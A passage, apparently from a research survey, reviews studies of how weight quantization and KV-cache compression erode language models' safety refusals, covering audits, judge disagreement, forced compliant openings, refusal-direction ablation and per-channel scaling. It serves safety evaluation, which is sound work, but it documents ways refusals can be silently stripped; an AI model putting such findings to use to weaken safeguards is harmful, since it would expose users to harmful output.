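It is less certain that rounding caused all of this. The GGUF builds ran in Ollama, which is built on llama.cpp, while the AWQ and GPTQ builds used the AutoAWQ and AutoGPTQ libraries. The row counts imply one baseline per model, apparently taken from the GGUF series, so the AWQ and GPTQ comparisons probably mix a change of format with a change of software. The differences Blagojevich and Sunderland found between engines, at most 16 answers in 2,400, are far too small to explain such losses, but prompt formatting could matter much more. Ollama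 normally wraps each request in the model's chat template, the markers that surrounded requests during safety training. A script using another library has to add these markers itself, and a model may refuse less without them. The 8-point rise in BERTScore also suggests that something besides rounding changed, since rounding rarely improves a model that much. Running the original models through the same libraries would separate the effect of rounding from that of the software.

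The headline losses also seem to come from searching replies for refusal phrases. By the labels of the main judge, Gemma 3 12B, GPTQ builds lost at most 51.36 points, so their losses are smaller but still large. Q3_K_S builds moved by at most 8.18 points by the same labels, which would put the one hidden-danger row in that format below the ten-point threshold. Kadadekar still reports that relabelling by a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, did not change the class of any of the ten rows.

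The audit's other argument against using quality as a proxy for safety is weaker. It correlated quality measures with safety measures within each model, and all 36 pairings had a positive correlation in some models and a negative one in others. But if quality and safety were unrelated, all six models would show the same sign for a given pairing only about 3% of the time, so noise would usually produce mixed signs too, especially with so few builds per model. The mixed signs show that the correlation is unreliable, but most of the evidence against the proxy comes from the hidden-danger rows.

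### A screen based on refusal wording

Builds that lost refusals also tended to word the remaining ones differently. Their refusals opened in more varied ways and ran longer. Kadadekar turned this into a score, the Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI), from four features:

- the share of refusals that use the most common opening
- the rate of distinct openings
- the entropy of the openings, a measure of how evenly refusals spread across them
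- the average length of a refusal.

For each feature, the method takes the absolute change from the baseline and rescales it to a value φ between 0 and 1 across all the builds. The score is the weighted sum

$$\mathrm{RTSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\,\varphi_i$$

where each weight *w* is proportional to the strength of that feature's correlation with lost refusals. In the GPTQ build of the smallest Llama, the share of the most common opening fell by 0.335 and the average refusal grew by about 68 tokens. Its score was 0.43, above the 0.40 line for high risk.

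With a cutoff of 0.10, the screen flagged all ten hidden-danger and near-hidden-danger rows and left 23 of the 45 builds in the low-risk group. The result held when Kadadekar refitted the weights 45 times, leaving out a different build each time, though the four features and the cutoff stayed the same. With only ten cases, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate extends down to 72%. The rate of distinct openings alone caught nine of the ten. The screen saves only a modest amount of work, because it requires replies to harmful requests from both the baseline and the build, and collecting those replies is already much of the safety test.

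Kadadekar then looked for internal signs that could identify the dangerous builds, using the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds and their 16-bit originals. Neither uncertainty about the first token nor changes in the model's confidence separated the dangerous builds from the others. The refusal direction hardly changed, with a cosine similarity to the original's above 0.97 in every build (1 means the same direction). Cosine similarity ignores length, so the signal along that direction could still have weakened.

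Kadadekar found only one clear effect. In each layer examined, the 5% of neurons whose responses differed most between harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as the other neurons. But this was equally true of builds that kept their refusals. With only 11 builds, the tests could have missed a moderate difference, and if prompt formatting caused some of the failures, measuring the weights would probably not reveal it.

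### Precision and sampling temperature together

Most audits use a single sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. At temperature 0, the model always chooses the most likely token. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) varies temperature and precision together. It tests nine models from six families at 16 bits, 8 bits (GPTQ) and 4 bits (AWQ), each at six temperatures from 0 to 1. A panel of six judge models labelled about 322,000 replies from 161 configurations.

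In seven of the nine models, the 4-bit build's attack success rate (the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful reply) was no higher than the original's. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model before quantization, where the rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. These results are much more reassuring about AWQ than Kadadekar's, in which three of five AWQ builds lost at least 15 points of refusal without losing quality.

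Temperature had a larger effect on consistency than on average attack success. Among vulnerable models, the measure of decision instability reached 53.0% at temperature 1, even where average attack success changed only modestly. The average can hide this instability, just as accuracy hides flips. Instability helps a user who can resubmit a refused request, since one harmful reply may be enough.

Prasad and Pal also asked whether quantization and a higher temperature together raise attack success by more than the sum of their separate effects. Their interaction index, which is zero when the effects simply add, ran from −0.195 to +0.045 and was mostly negative, so the combined effect was usually smaller than the sum. They conclude that 4-bit and 8-bit builds can be reasonable for strongly aligned models, but that anyone making safety claims at higher temperatures should report stability over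 repeated samples.

### Why the results differ

The audits disagree partly because their models differ in how firmly they refuse before compression. SmolLM3-3B fits the earlier account of margins, since a model that already complies with many harmful requests probably makes many of its refusals by a small margin. The models' size and age matter too. Hong and colleagues used models from 2023, and Kadadekar used models from 2023 and 2024 with at most about 7 billion parameters. Kadadekar warns against applying the findings to much larger systems without repeating the audit.

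*QuantiBias* reports a different result for a recent model, Qwen3.6-27B, which refused 98% of directly harmful requests at every quantized level, down to 1.13 bits per weight. Its over-refusal rate stayed near 33%, so it did not maintain its refusals by declining more requests in general. Its score on a corrected version of MMLU fell from 95.2% to 87.7% at the lowest level, the reverse of the hidden-danger pattern. Results from one model family do not establish a rule for large models, but they show that a quantized build can lose general ability before it loses plain refusals.

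Builds with the same label can also differ in their average bits per weight, because files usually keep some components at higher precision. *QuantiBias* calculates this average by dividing the total size of the weights by the number of parameters. The "4-bit" build of Qwen3.6-27B held 5.24 bits per weight and the "2-bit" build 2.79. An audit that groups results by label may combine builds with quite different degrees of compression.

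The choice of calibration text adds further variation for GPTQ and AWQ. Hong and colleagues repeated their 3-bit and 4-bit compression with three random calibration samples. Some GPTQ scores varied between samples by more than 5 points at 4 bits and by as much as 15 points at 3 bits. MMLU scores did not reveal this variation. An audit that makes only one GPTQ build per model can therefore report an unusually good or bad result from one calibration sample as if it were a property of the method.

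### How much depends on the judge

The choice of scoring method can change a measured refusal rate by more than compression does. For Kadadekar's Q4_K_M build of Mistral 7B, phrase matching and the judge gave refusal rates 65.45 points apart, more than the largest change the judge found in any build. Two language-model judges agreed much better, on 91.1% of the AdvBench replies. They differed mainly over replies that supply harmful content after a disclaimer, which one of them, Claude Sonnet 4, scored more strictly.

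*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) reports two runs of SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests, each scored by a different judge. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as judge, the 16-bit Qwen3-4B complied with 14.67% of 300 requests and the 4-bit version with 19.00%. With a Mistral model that SORRY-Bench's makers fine-tuned for judging, the 16-bit version complied with 35.92% of 426 requests and the 4-bit version with 44.13%. Compliance was therefore higher in the 4-bit version in both runs, by 4.33 points in the first and 8.22 in the second. The two runs did not use identical requests, so the change of judge may not explain the whole difference between them.

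The choice of judge can even affect whether a measured rate appears to rise with compression. When *QuantiBias* scored open-ended answers for stereotypes, the rate rose with compression under a judge from the same family as the tested model, but was higher and roughly flat under Claude Sonnet 5. A panel of six judges, like Prasad and Pal's, reduces the influence of one unusual judge but not of mistakes that all six share. Checking judges against human labels helps more. Von Rad and colleagues did this on 200 replies and found that GPT-4o matched the human labels 97% of the time and a smaller classifier 91%.

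### Small samples and broken builds

Refusal tests are often too small to detect modest changes. Kadadekar's refusal losses are all multiples of 1/220, which suggests 220 prompts per build. If the original model and the build differ on 10% of those prompts, the smallest change the test can reliably detect is about 6 percentage points, according to the formula from Zhuang and colleagues. The small changes in the Q4_K_M builds are therefore compatible with either no effect or a real loss of a few points.

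Agnihotri and colleagues unintentionally show how much a measured change in compliance can depend on which requests are tested. They set aside 24 of their SORRY-Bench requests for a separate experiment. On those 24, the 4-bit build complied 4.17 percentage points less often than the original, a difference of one reply. On the other 426, with the same models and judge, it complied 8.22 percentage points more often.

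Sampling only one reply per prompt also adds noise. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen tested four models on 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. For between 18% and 28% of the prompts, whether the model refused depended on the combination. An audit that samples one reply from the original model and one from the compressed model will count some of these changes as effects of compression. Sampling at temperature 0 removes most of this randomness, but the audit then tests only the model's most likely reply.

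Some quantized builds are broken, and these can produce the largest shifts in refusal. Agnihotri and colleagues' 4-bit build of Qwen3-1.7B complied with 77.56% of harmful requests, compared with 56.67% for the original. But 42% of its replies failed a coherence test based on repeated three-word sequences, up from 3%, and its score on a programming test fell from 41.46% to 9.15%. When asked for an insult, it looped through sentences about "insinuating". The damage mostly didn't show up on multiple-choice tests, and the build's TruthfulQA score rose by almost 3 points. Unless an audit reports coherence alongside refusal, readers can't distinguish a broken model from one that has become more willing to help with harmful requests.

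### Why an audit cannot identify the cause

Audits compare finished builds, which usually differ in several ways at once. Prasad and Pal used GPTQ for all their 8-bit builds and AWQ for all their 4-bit ones, so their results do not separate the effect of bit width from that of the method. In Kadadekar's audit, the format and the software changed together. Even with the engine, prompts and judge held fixed, refusals could drop because rounding damages refusal in particular, or because the model's refusals were so fragile that any disturbance of that size would have removed them. Telling these explanations apart requires a different comparison, such as the one between quantization and matched perturbations of the same model in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026).

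## Controlled experiments on what rounding does to refusal

Rounding could make a model lose a refusal because of the size of the errors alone or because of their particular pattern, and the difference matters for testing. If only size matters, the number of bits per weight should give a fair idea of the damage. If the pattern matters, two 4-bit builds of the same model can behave differently, so testers have to check both.

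*QuantiBias* sets out a version of the size view, in which the bit width determines the size of the disturbance. One way to test this view is to disturb the weights by the same amount using something other than rounding. Ege Kaya did this for refusal in November 2026, in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* Gong and colleagues (2024) had earlier done it for general task performance and, by Kaya's account, found that rounding behaved like artificial noise in some model families but not in others.

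### Forced and free starts

Kaya tested three small chat models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. The main 4-bit format was plain rounding in groups of 64 weights, the default in mlx-lm, a program for running models on Apple computers. Kaya limited replies to 128 tokens and used greedy decoding (temperature 0), whereas deployed models usually sample. Qwen2.5-14B judged whether each reply complied with the request.

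In the *forced start*, each model received 562 harmful requests with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply already in place. Kaya took these openings from a copy of the original model with its refusal direction removed, and used the same openings for every build of a model. This tests how easily refusal can be overcome. It is not a realistic attack, because anyone who holds the weights can remove the safety training directly. In the *free start*, the models received 400 jailbreak prompts from the WildJailbreak collection and wrote their own openings.

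Kaya pre-registered the main tests and decision rules, writing them down before collecting the data for them. Pre-registration stops a researcher from picking out whichever comparison looks striking. The record is a private repository whose history Kaya offers on request, which is weaker than a public registry. The free-start test shows why pre-registration is useful. On 200 trial prompts, the 4-bit Llama complied 14.5 percentage points less often than its original, and the 4-bit Qwen3-4B complied 10.0 points more often. On the 400 new prompts, Llama's drop persisted at 10.3 points, but Qwen3-4B's increase shrank to 3.8 points and was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

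### What an 8-bit build changes

Both the original and the compressed build responded to every prompt. The overall rate can change only through prompts on which their labels differ. If compression has no net effect, these should split about evenly between the two directions. Kaya used McNemar's test, which calculates how likely a split at least as uneven as the observed one would be in that case.

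The baseline was an 8-bit build, which gave reference text almost exactly the same likelihood as the original did. Even so, only 7–35% of its forced-start replies matched the original's token for token, depending on the model. The judge's label changed on 9.6% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B, 10.1% for Llama-3.2-3B and 3.0% for Qwen3-4B. The rates of harmful replies changed by only +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points, none of them significant. When Kaya regenerated 100 replies from the unchanged weights of two of the models, the text was identical every time, so the software was not causing the differences. Kaya's explanation is that a forced start leaves many replies close to the boundary between complying and refusing, where changing one early token can determine the rest of the reply.

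A single prompt that the original model refuses and the compressed build answers is weak evidence against the build. At 4 bits, the judge's label for Llama changed on 104 of the 562 forced-start prompts, 52 in each direction. When Kaya turned on random sampling, two runs of the original Llama disagreed on 18.9% of prompts, about as often as the original and the 4-bit build did (19.4%).

### Opposite shifts in two models

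With a forced start, the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content on 24.2% of requests, compared with 18.0% for the original model, a rise of 6.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 9.8). Only the 4-bit model's reply was harmful on 68 prompts, and only the original's was on 33. The other two models showed no significant change.

The rise estimated from human labels is 19.4 points, with an interval of 6.0 to 33.4. Kaya was the only labeller and read the replies in pairs without knowing which came from the build. The labelled pairs included all 101 in which the judge labelled the two replies differently, but only 50 of the other 461. Among the 101, Kaya labelled only the build's reply harmful in 34 and only the original's in 9. That difference of 25 prompts accounts for 4.4 points, and the remaining 15 come from the 50 sampled pairs, where a single pair could represent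 about 16 prompts. The human labels are therefore much stronger evidence for the direction of the shift than for its size.

The judge's main error was missing harmful replies. In results weighted to represent all the prompts, the judge found harmful content in 21.1% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies, while Kaya found it in 38.3%. Many replies opened with something like a refusal, then began to comply, and reached the 128-token limit at about that point. The judge tended to count a reply only if it contained the harmful content itself, while Kaya also counted replies that had clearly begun to provide it. For both Qwen models, the judge's agreement with Kaya fell below the standard Kaya had set in advance. The judge was also a 4-bit model from the Qwen family. Tripling the length limit on a sample of 150 prompts did not remove the shift.

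With the free start, the change went in the opposite direction and appeared in a different model. The original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of the jailbreak prompts, and its 4-bit build complied with 34.8%. Only the original complied on 54 prompts, and only the 4-bit build complied on 13. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a million tries. This test has no human labels, but a second judge, Llama Guard 3, also found a drop in compliance of 7.2 points. The 8-bit build showed no significant change.

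When Kaya forced the replies to these same jailbreaks to begin with "Sure, here is", Llama's shift shrank to nearly zero (−1.3 points). The effect therefore seems to depend on how the model opens its reply. Qwen2.5-3B did not shift significantly on these prompts with or without the forced opening, so its own effect may require a more strongly compliant opening or a different kind of request.

### Why the extra refusals are not added safety

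A safer model would refuse more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones. Kaya also gave the models 210 harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, and the 4-bit Llama refused 15.2% of them, while the original refused 9.5%. This comparison was not pre-registered, and its p-value of 0.017 is not corrected for multiple tests. On plainly worded harmless requests from XSTest, the refusal rate barely changed. The 4-bit model seems to have become more likely to refuse requests written in the jailbreak style, whether or not they are harmful.

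A rough calculation supports the same conclusion. The statistic d′ measures how well a model separates two kinds of request, by converting the refusal rate for each into standard deviations on a normal curve and taking the difference. If every jailbreak that Llama did not fulfil counts as a refusal, d′ was 1.44 for the original model and 1.42 for the 4-bit build. The 4-bit build refused more of both kinds but was no better at telling them apart.

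Over-refusal can also fall. The 4-bit Qwen3-4B refused harmless jailbreak-style requests 8.6 percentage points less often than the original model. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) also reports increases in some models and decreases in others on XSTest. At 4 bits, refusal of safe prompts rose by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Two other models also changed significantly, one up and one down. These changes largely cancelled out in the average across all the paper's models, which was 18.6% at 16 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits. None of the 8-bit changes was significant.

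### Disturbances of the same size

Loss of general ability does not explain the two shifts well. Kaya measured this loss by the likelihood each build assigned to the original model's replies to 200 harmless prompts. For Qwen2.5-3B, the likelihood fell more in the MXFP4 build than in the default 4-bit build, but the MXFP4 build's forced-start behaviour did not shift. Of the three models, Llama-3.2-3B had the smallest drop in likelihood at 4 bits but the largest free-start shift.

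That leaves the question of size against pattern, which Kaya tested by building models with artificial errors. The four weights rounded in the opening section, 0.70, 0.31, −0.12 and 0.04, had rounding errors of 0, −0.01, +0.02 and −0.04. The controls alter the 16-bit weights as follows:

- **Real error.** Adding the same four errors gives the build's weights without 4-bit storage. If the shift remains, the software that runs 4-bit files did not cause it.
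- **Shuffled error.** The same four numbers go to different weights, for example −0.04, 0, −0.01 and +0.02. If only the collection of error values mattered, the shift would survive.
- **Gaussian error.** Bell-shaped random noise replaces the errors, scaled to the same overall size in each row of weights. This tests size alone.
- **Mirror image.** Subtracting the errors gives 0.70, 0.32, −0.14 and 0.08. Every weight moves exactly as far as it does under rounding, but the other way. If only the distance mattered, the shift would be the same.
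- **Half and double dose.** Multiplying the errors by ½ or 2 tests whether the behaviour changes in step with them.

Kaya ran the full set only on the two combinations of model and start that had shown a shift. The table gives the change from the original in percentage points.

| Build | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---:|---:|
| Actual 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Real error in 16-bit weights | +4.8 | −10.7 |
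| Half dose | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double dose | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Mirror image | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled error, three versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian error, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |

The six random versions averaged +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama, close to zero in both cases. The mirror images moved the models in the opposite direction to the real errors. Neither mirror result is significant on its own, but each differs clearly from the result for the actual build. Let *s*(*a*) be the shift when the error is multiplied by *a*, so that the mirror image is *a* = −1. The shift then divides into a part that reverses with the error and a part that does not:

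$$s_{\text{reversing}} = \frac{s(1)-s(-1)}{2}, \qquad s_{\text{fixed}} = \frac{s(1)+s(-1)}{2}$$

For Llama these are −7.0 and −3.3 points, and for Qwen2.5-3B they are +4.6 and +1.6. So most of each shift depends on which direction rounding happened to push the weights.

This does not show that rounding is worse for refusal than random noise of the same size. Llama's results with the six random versions ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points. Their standard deviation is about 5 points, partly because the number of prompts was limited, so the actual rounded build lies less than two standard deviations from their average. Kaya's confidence intervals allow for the choice of prompts but not for having only six random versions.

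Llama may also tend to refuse more whenever its weights are disturbed. Its shuffled versions complied 4.8 points less on average, about half the real shift. MXFP4 reduced its compliance by 16.0 points, although the MXFP4 errors were almost unrelated to those of plain rounding, with a cosine similarity of 0.07. The evidence that the pattern of errors determines the direction of the shift is clearer for Qwen2.5-3B.

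Other 4-bit methods give more direct evidence against relying on bit width. AWQ reproduced Qwen2.5-3B's shift (+4.8 points) but not Llama's (+1.0). Q4_K_M, the k-quant from llama.cpp, did not shift either model significantly, which fits the small changes that *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* found in that format. On Qwen2.5-3B, Q4_K_M used 5.00 bits per weight, the same as a plain-rounding build with groups of 32 that raised harmful replies by 4.1 points. Audits that use different builds can therefore disagree about the same model. The experiment covered three models of 3–4 billion parameters from two developers, so it cannot show whether a larger model would shift, or in which direction.

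### A change that a likelihood check would probably miss

In both models, the shift grew roughly in proportion to the dose. The half-dose build of Llama matters most in practice, because someone who checked only perplexity would probably approve it. Its rate of compliance with jailbreaks was 5.8 points lower than the original's, but its perplexity on the reference replies was only about 0.5% higher (a fall of 0.005 per token in average log-likelihood). No ordinary quantizer produces this build, but the actual 4-bit build of Llama had nearly twice the shift, and its perplexity on the same replies rose by only about 4%.

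### The refusal direction is a weak guide

If rounding changes refusal by moving activations along the refusal direction, measuring that movement might replace some of the behavioural testing. Kaya recorded how far each build's activations lay along the original model's refusal direction as the build began to write. The activations moved away from refusal by 0.80 in the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B and slightly towards it, by 0.13, in the 4-bit Llama. The mirror images moved them the other way in both models.

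But the same movement appeared in builds whose behaviour had not changed. One Gaussian version of Qwen2.5-3B moved 0.66 away from refusal without becoming significantly more compliant. The 4-bit build moved further under a free start (1.42) than under a forced one, although only the forced start changed its behaviour. Llama's double-dose build refused the most jailbreaks, even though its activations moved away from refusal. Across all the builds, movement and compliance were only weakly correlated, at −0.44 for Qwen2.5-3B (not significant) and −0.54 for Llama (barely significant).

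Quantization can also rotate the direction itself. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.965, an angle of about 15 degrees, between the directions in Qwen2.5-1.5B before and after simulated 4-bit rounding. At 8 bits the similarity was 0.9999. Estimates from separate halves of the prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.982, so the 4-bit rotation was larger than the measurement error. The split-half comparison is needed to interpret a figure such as 0.97, which can look like no change at all.

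### First-token margins and chat formatting

*A First-Order Theory of Decision Flips under Post-Training Quantization* (Razan and Shivam, 2026) also compared rounding with random noise, but looked only at the margin on the first token of the reply. According to Kaya's summary, real 4-bit rounding flipped more decisions than the noise model predicted, and the refusals that flipped to compliance were those with the smallest margins in the original model. First-token margins are easy to measure because nobody has to generate or judge a reply, but they miss replies that open with a refusal and then comply, as many of Qwen2.5-3B's did.

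Experiments on tasks other than refusal support both points. Blagojevich and Sunderland predicted in advance that flips would cluster where the original model was unsure. For Clef-flash, the questions on which the original gave its top answer a probability below 0.7 made up 16.3% of the test but accounted for 86–100% of the flips, depending on the build. Some of the chat models that Shewale and colleagues used as judges flipped decisions with margins of three to five standard deviations, which parallels the noise model's undercount. A small margin is therefore a good sign that a refusal is at risk, but a large margin does not guarantee that the refusal will survive rounding.

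A build can also fail because it handles the chat template badly. Park, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Quantization Breaks the Format*, wrote compliant openings into the model's side of the conversation in GGUF builds, much as in the forced start. Kaya reports that the failures Park, Kim and Lee found at 2 bits were concentrated in the smallest models. Kaya also found a formatting failure at 4 bits. On 200 harmless prompts, the MXFP4 build of Qwen2.5-3B failed to end its turn and invented the user's next message in 10.5% of replies. When Kaya converted the rounded weights back to 16-bit storage, this still happened in 8.5% of replies, so the cause was the rounded weights, not the software running them.

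## Experiments on compressing the attention cache

Compressing the KV cache on the server can change a model's behaviour even when its weights stay as the developer released them. The model reads the whole cache for every token it writes, so a smaller cache makes long replies faster and leaves room for more users. In *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs*, Zhang (2026) fitted 1.76 million tokens of cache for Llama-3.1-8B on one graphics card at 8 bits and 2.87 million at about 4 bits.

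Operators choose the cache format when they start the server. Cache handling can alter answers even without compression. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports that some of Qwen2.5-7B's answers at 16 bits depended on whether llama.cpp's cache was on. Quantizing the weights to 8 bits raised the rate of these differences by 22.1 percentage points, and quantizing further to Q4_K_M raised it by another 23.0.

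### Counting lost refusals

Xu and colleagues measured how cache compression affects refusal in eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They used 1,894 prompts, of which they wrote 63 and took the rest from AdvBench, HarmBench, XSTest and the instruction-following test IFEval. They left the weights at 16 bits, rounded the keys and values, and converted them back to 16 bits before the model used them. This reproduces the rounding error without special hardware. The models used greedy decoding, and WildGuard labelled the replies.

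Their main measure, ConditionalFlip, is the share of the original's refusals that become compliance when the cache has *b* bits:

$$\mathrm{ConditionalFlip}_b = \frac{\text{requests refused at 16 bits but answered at } b \text{ bits}}{\text{requests refused at 16 bits}}$$

The measure counts only lost refusals, so new refusals do not offset them. The table therefore also gives the overall refusal rate on the 520 AdvBench requests.

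| Model and cache precision | Perplexity, 16-bit → compressed | Refusal rate (%), 16-bit → compressed | Refusals lost (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral-7B, 4 bits | 5.22 → 5.37 | 63.1 → 61.9 | 15.2 |
| Yi-1.5-9B, 3 bits | 5.30 → 6.66 | 91.9 → 74.6 | 20.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 3 bits | 6.43 → 30.96 | 93.1 → 96.3 | 1.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 3 bits | 7.73 → 11.72 | 99.0 → 98.3 | 0.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 2 bits | 7.73 → 2,589 | 99.0 → 8.1 | 91.8 |
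| Qwen-2.5-7B, 4 bits | 6.52 → 44,985 | 99.0 → 10.0 | 90.3 |

Xu and colleagues present Mistral-7B as the main example of a silent failure, since it lost 15.2% of its refusals at 4 bits while perplexity rose by a factor of only 1.03. But the refusal rates imply that, while it stopped refusing 50 requests, it started refusing about 44 others, so the overall rate fell by just 1.2 points. At 3 bits the rate rose slightly. This looks like the pattern Kaya found with rounded weights, where near-ties between refusing and complying flipped in both directions. Mistral-7B refused fewer than two-thirds of the requests even before compression. A system prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests cut the loss at 4 bits from 15.2% to 0.6%.

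Yi-1.5-9B is a better example of perplexity understating a loss of refusals. At 3 bits, its perplexity rose by about a quarter and its refusal rate fell by 17 points, with almost no new refusals to offset the loss.

Qwen-2.5-7B began to collapse at 6 bits, where it lost 28% of its refusals of direct requests in the researchers' own prompt set. Ordinary quality checks would have ruled out this setting, because perplexity had risen to 1,803, about 277 times its original value, and the share of IFEval prompts on which the model followed every instruction had fallen from 69.5% to 16.8%. Gemma-2-9B's collapse at 2 bits was just as easy to detect. Llama-3.1-8B erred in the other direction at 3 bits, where it kept nearly all its refusals but also refused 30.4% of harmless XSTest prompts, up from 7.6%.

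No single precision was safe for every model. Larger models tolerated more compression, but their refusals still collapsed when precision was low enough. Qwen-2.5-72B lost 0.2% of its refusals at 4 bits and 98.4% at 2 bits.

At the lowest precisions, the labels become hard to interpret because WildGuard can count broken text as a refusal. For Llama-3.1-8B at 3 bits, rounding only the keys removed 18 refusals, but rounding both keys and values removed only 8. On the 16 requests that explain the gap, rounding both produced garbled replies averaging 76 characters. The same problem may explain why Qwen-2.5-7B at 4 bits appeared to refuse 97.2% of harmless XSTest prompts while complying with most of AdvBench. Mislabelling does not account for the collapses themselves, since WildGuard's labels closely matched human ones.

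### How one large channel can erase a small one

Xu and colleagues propose an explanation that starts from the outliers described earlier. Suppose a layer's keys have a large channel, whose values reach 14, and a small channel that holds 0.6 for harmful requests and −0.6 for harmless ones. If both channels share one 4-bit scale, the step is 14/7 = 2, so 0.6 and −0.6 both round to zero and the model can no longer use the small channel to tell the requests apart. If the small channel has its own scale, its step is about 0.09 and rounding preserves the difference.

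Now suppose the large channel is instead the one that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, with a value of 10.9 for harmful requests and 10.2 for harmless ones. With a step of 2, both round to 10. Giving that channel its own scale does not help, because its largest value is still 14 and so the step stays the same. Only more bits would preserve the difference.

Xu and colleagues derive how much of the squared error in the refusal-carrying channels disappears when every channel gets its own scale:

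$$1 - \frac{\overline{R_c^2}}{R^2}$$

Here *R_c* is the range of a channel that carries refusal, the bar denotes an average over those channels, and *R* is the largest range in the layer. In the example, separate scales remove 99.8% of the error if the small channel carries refusal and none if the large one does. The result is about squared error and assumes the usual model of rounding noise. Applying it to refusals also requires assuming that less error means fewer lost refusals.

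### The per-channel test

Nobody can read off directly which channels carry refusal, so the researchers tested the idea through behaviour. They rounded one layer's cache at a time to 3 bits and found the layer where this removed the most refusals. There they compared one shared scale with a separate scale for each channel, and called the result Per-Channel Reduction (PCR):

$$\mathrm{PCR} = 1 - \frac{\text{share of refusals lost with separate scales}}{\text{share of refusals lost with one shared scale}}$$

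In Mistral-7B the most sensitive layer lost 34.2% of refusals with a shared scale and 7.9% with separate ones, which gives a PCR of 77%. Xu and colleagues use the test to sort models into three failure types:

- *Outlier-crushes-safety*: PCR is above 70%. Small channels carry refusal, and finer scales should restore it.
- *Outlier-as-safety*: PCR is below 30%. Large channels carry refusal, and the sensitive layers need more bits.
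- *Multi-layer dilution*: many layers each contribute to the loss, so repairing one is not enough. In Yi-1.5-9B, 33 of the 48 layers each cost more than 10% of refusals when rounded alone.

Gemma-2-9B gives the best evidence that a shared scale can cause a collapse. At 2 bits, three ways of limiting the influence of outliers eliminated or nearly eliminated its 92% loss. Using a separate scale for each group of 64 channels reduced the loss to 2.7%, and KIVI, a published method that gives each key channel its own scale, reduced it to 2.9%. Rotating the vectors to spread large values over many channels reduced it to zero. Because perplexity had collapsed too, these repairs do not show that refusal was more vulnerable than the model's other abilities.

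There is much less evidence for the second type, because none of the eleven models had a PCR below 30%. The lowest was Yi-1.5-9B at 50%, and its PCR was about 90% when tested on AdvBench requests. Gemma-2-9B's PCR of 100% is based on three lost refusals. PCR also predicted the size of the benefit poorly in some models. DeepSeek-7B had a PCR of 87.5%, but at 2 bits KIVI prevented only 22% of its losses, about the same as for Qwen-2.5-7B, which had a PCR of 54.5%.

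One experiment on Qwen-2.5-7B does not fit easily with the simplest version of the account. Rounding all channels in the model's first layer removed 82.9% of refusals, but rounding only the half with the smallest values removed none. If those channels kept the layer's shared rounding step, refusal cannot reside in them. If they received a smaller step of their own, the experiment did not crush their values and provides little evidence either way.

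Xu and colleagues also state that the part of the activations that carries refusal is 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable to rounding noise than the whole. They derived this figure by assuming that refusal has between a hundredth and a thousandth of the average signal strength per dimension, a range they chose because it would explain the gap between perplexity and refusal. They did measure the rounding error along the refusal direction in two models. It was 8.2 times as large in Qwen-2.5-7B as in Mistral-7B, mostly because Qwen's total error was 4.5 times as large.

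The role of the keys is better established. Keys determine which earlier tokens the model attends to. At 4 bits, rounding only Qwen-2.5-7B's keys removed 92.2% of its refusals, while rounding only its values removed 0.6%. In Mistral-7B the effects were closer, at 11.6% for keys and 8.8% for values.

### Eight-bit floating-point caches

Most of these experiments simulated the rounding, but Xu and colleagues also ran Qwen-2.5-7B in vLLM, a widely used server program, with its cache in 8-bit floating point. With a 16-bit cache, the model refused 99 of 100 AdvBench requests. It lost 7 of those refusals (7.1%) with the e4m3 format, which has four exponent bits and three fraction bits, and 30 (30.3%) with e5m2, which has five exponent bits and two fraction bits. In simulation, rounding to evenly spaced 8-bit values had removed only 0.2% of refusals, so the number of bits alone is a poor guide to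 the risk.

The shared-scale account does not explain this result well. The e5m2 format rounds values near 10 to multiples of 2, but values near 0.6 to multiples of 0.125. Small channels therefore keep most of their detail, and the damage to Qwen probably came from errors in its large values.

Zhang's tests suggest that those values come from a fixed vector, called a bias, that models in the Qwen2 family add to every key. In the first layer of one reasoning model built on Qwen, the part of the keys shared across tokens made up 98% of their length. A component that is the same in every key does not affect which tokens the model attends to, but it makes the numbers large, so the rounding error swamps the part that differs between tokens.

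Zhang found that using an e4m3 cache in vLLM cut Qwen2.5-7B's score on the mathematics test MATH-500 from 71.2% to 1.6%. On the first 200 problems, keeping only the first layer's cache at 16 bits raised the score from 1.5% to 72.0%. Xu and colleagues traced most of Qwen's lost refusals to the same layer, so those losses were probably part of a general breakdown. However, Zhang did not test refusals, and Xu and colleagues found milder damage, with Qwen still refusing 93% of requests under the same cache format. This difference may be because Xu and colleagues used an older release of vLLM, and because errors have more chances to accumulate in a long calculation than in a short refusal.

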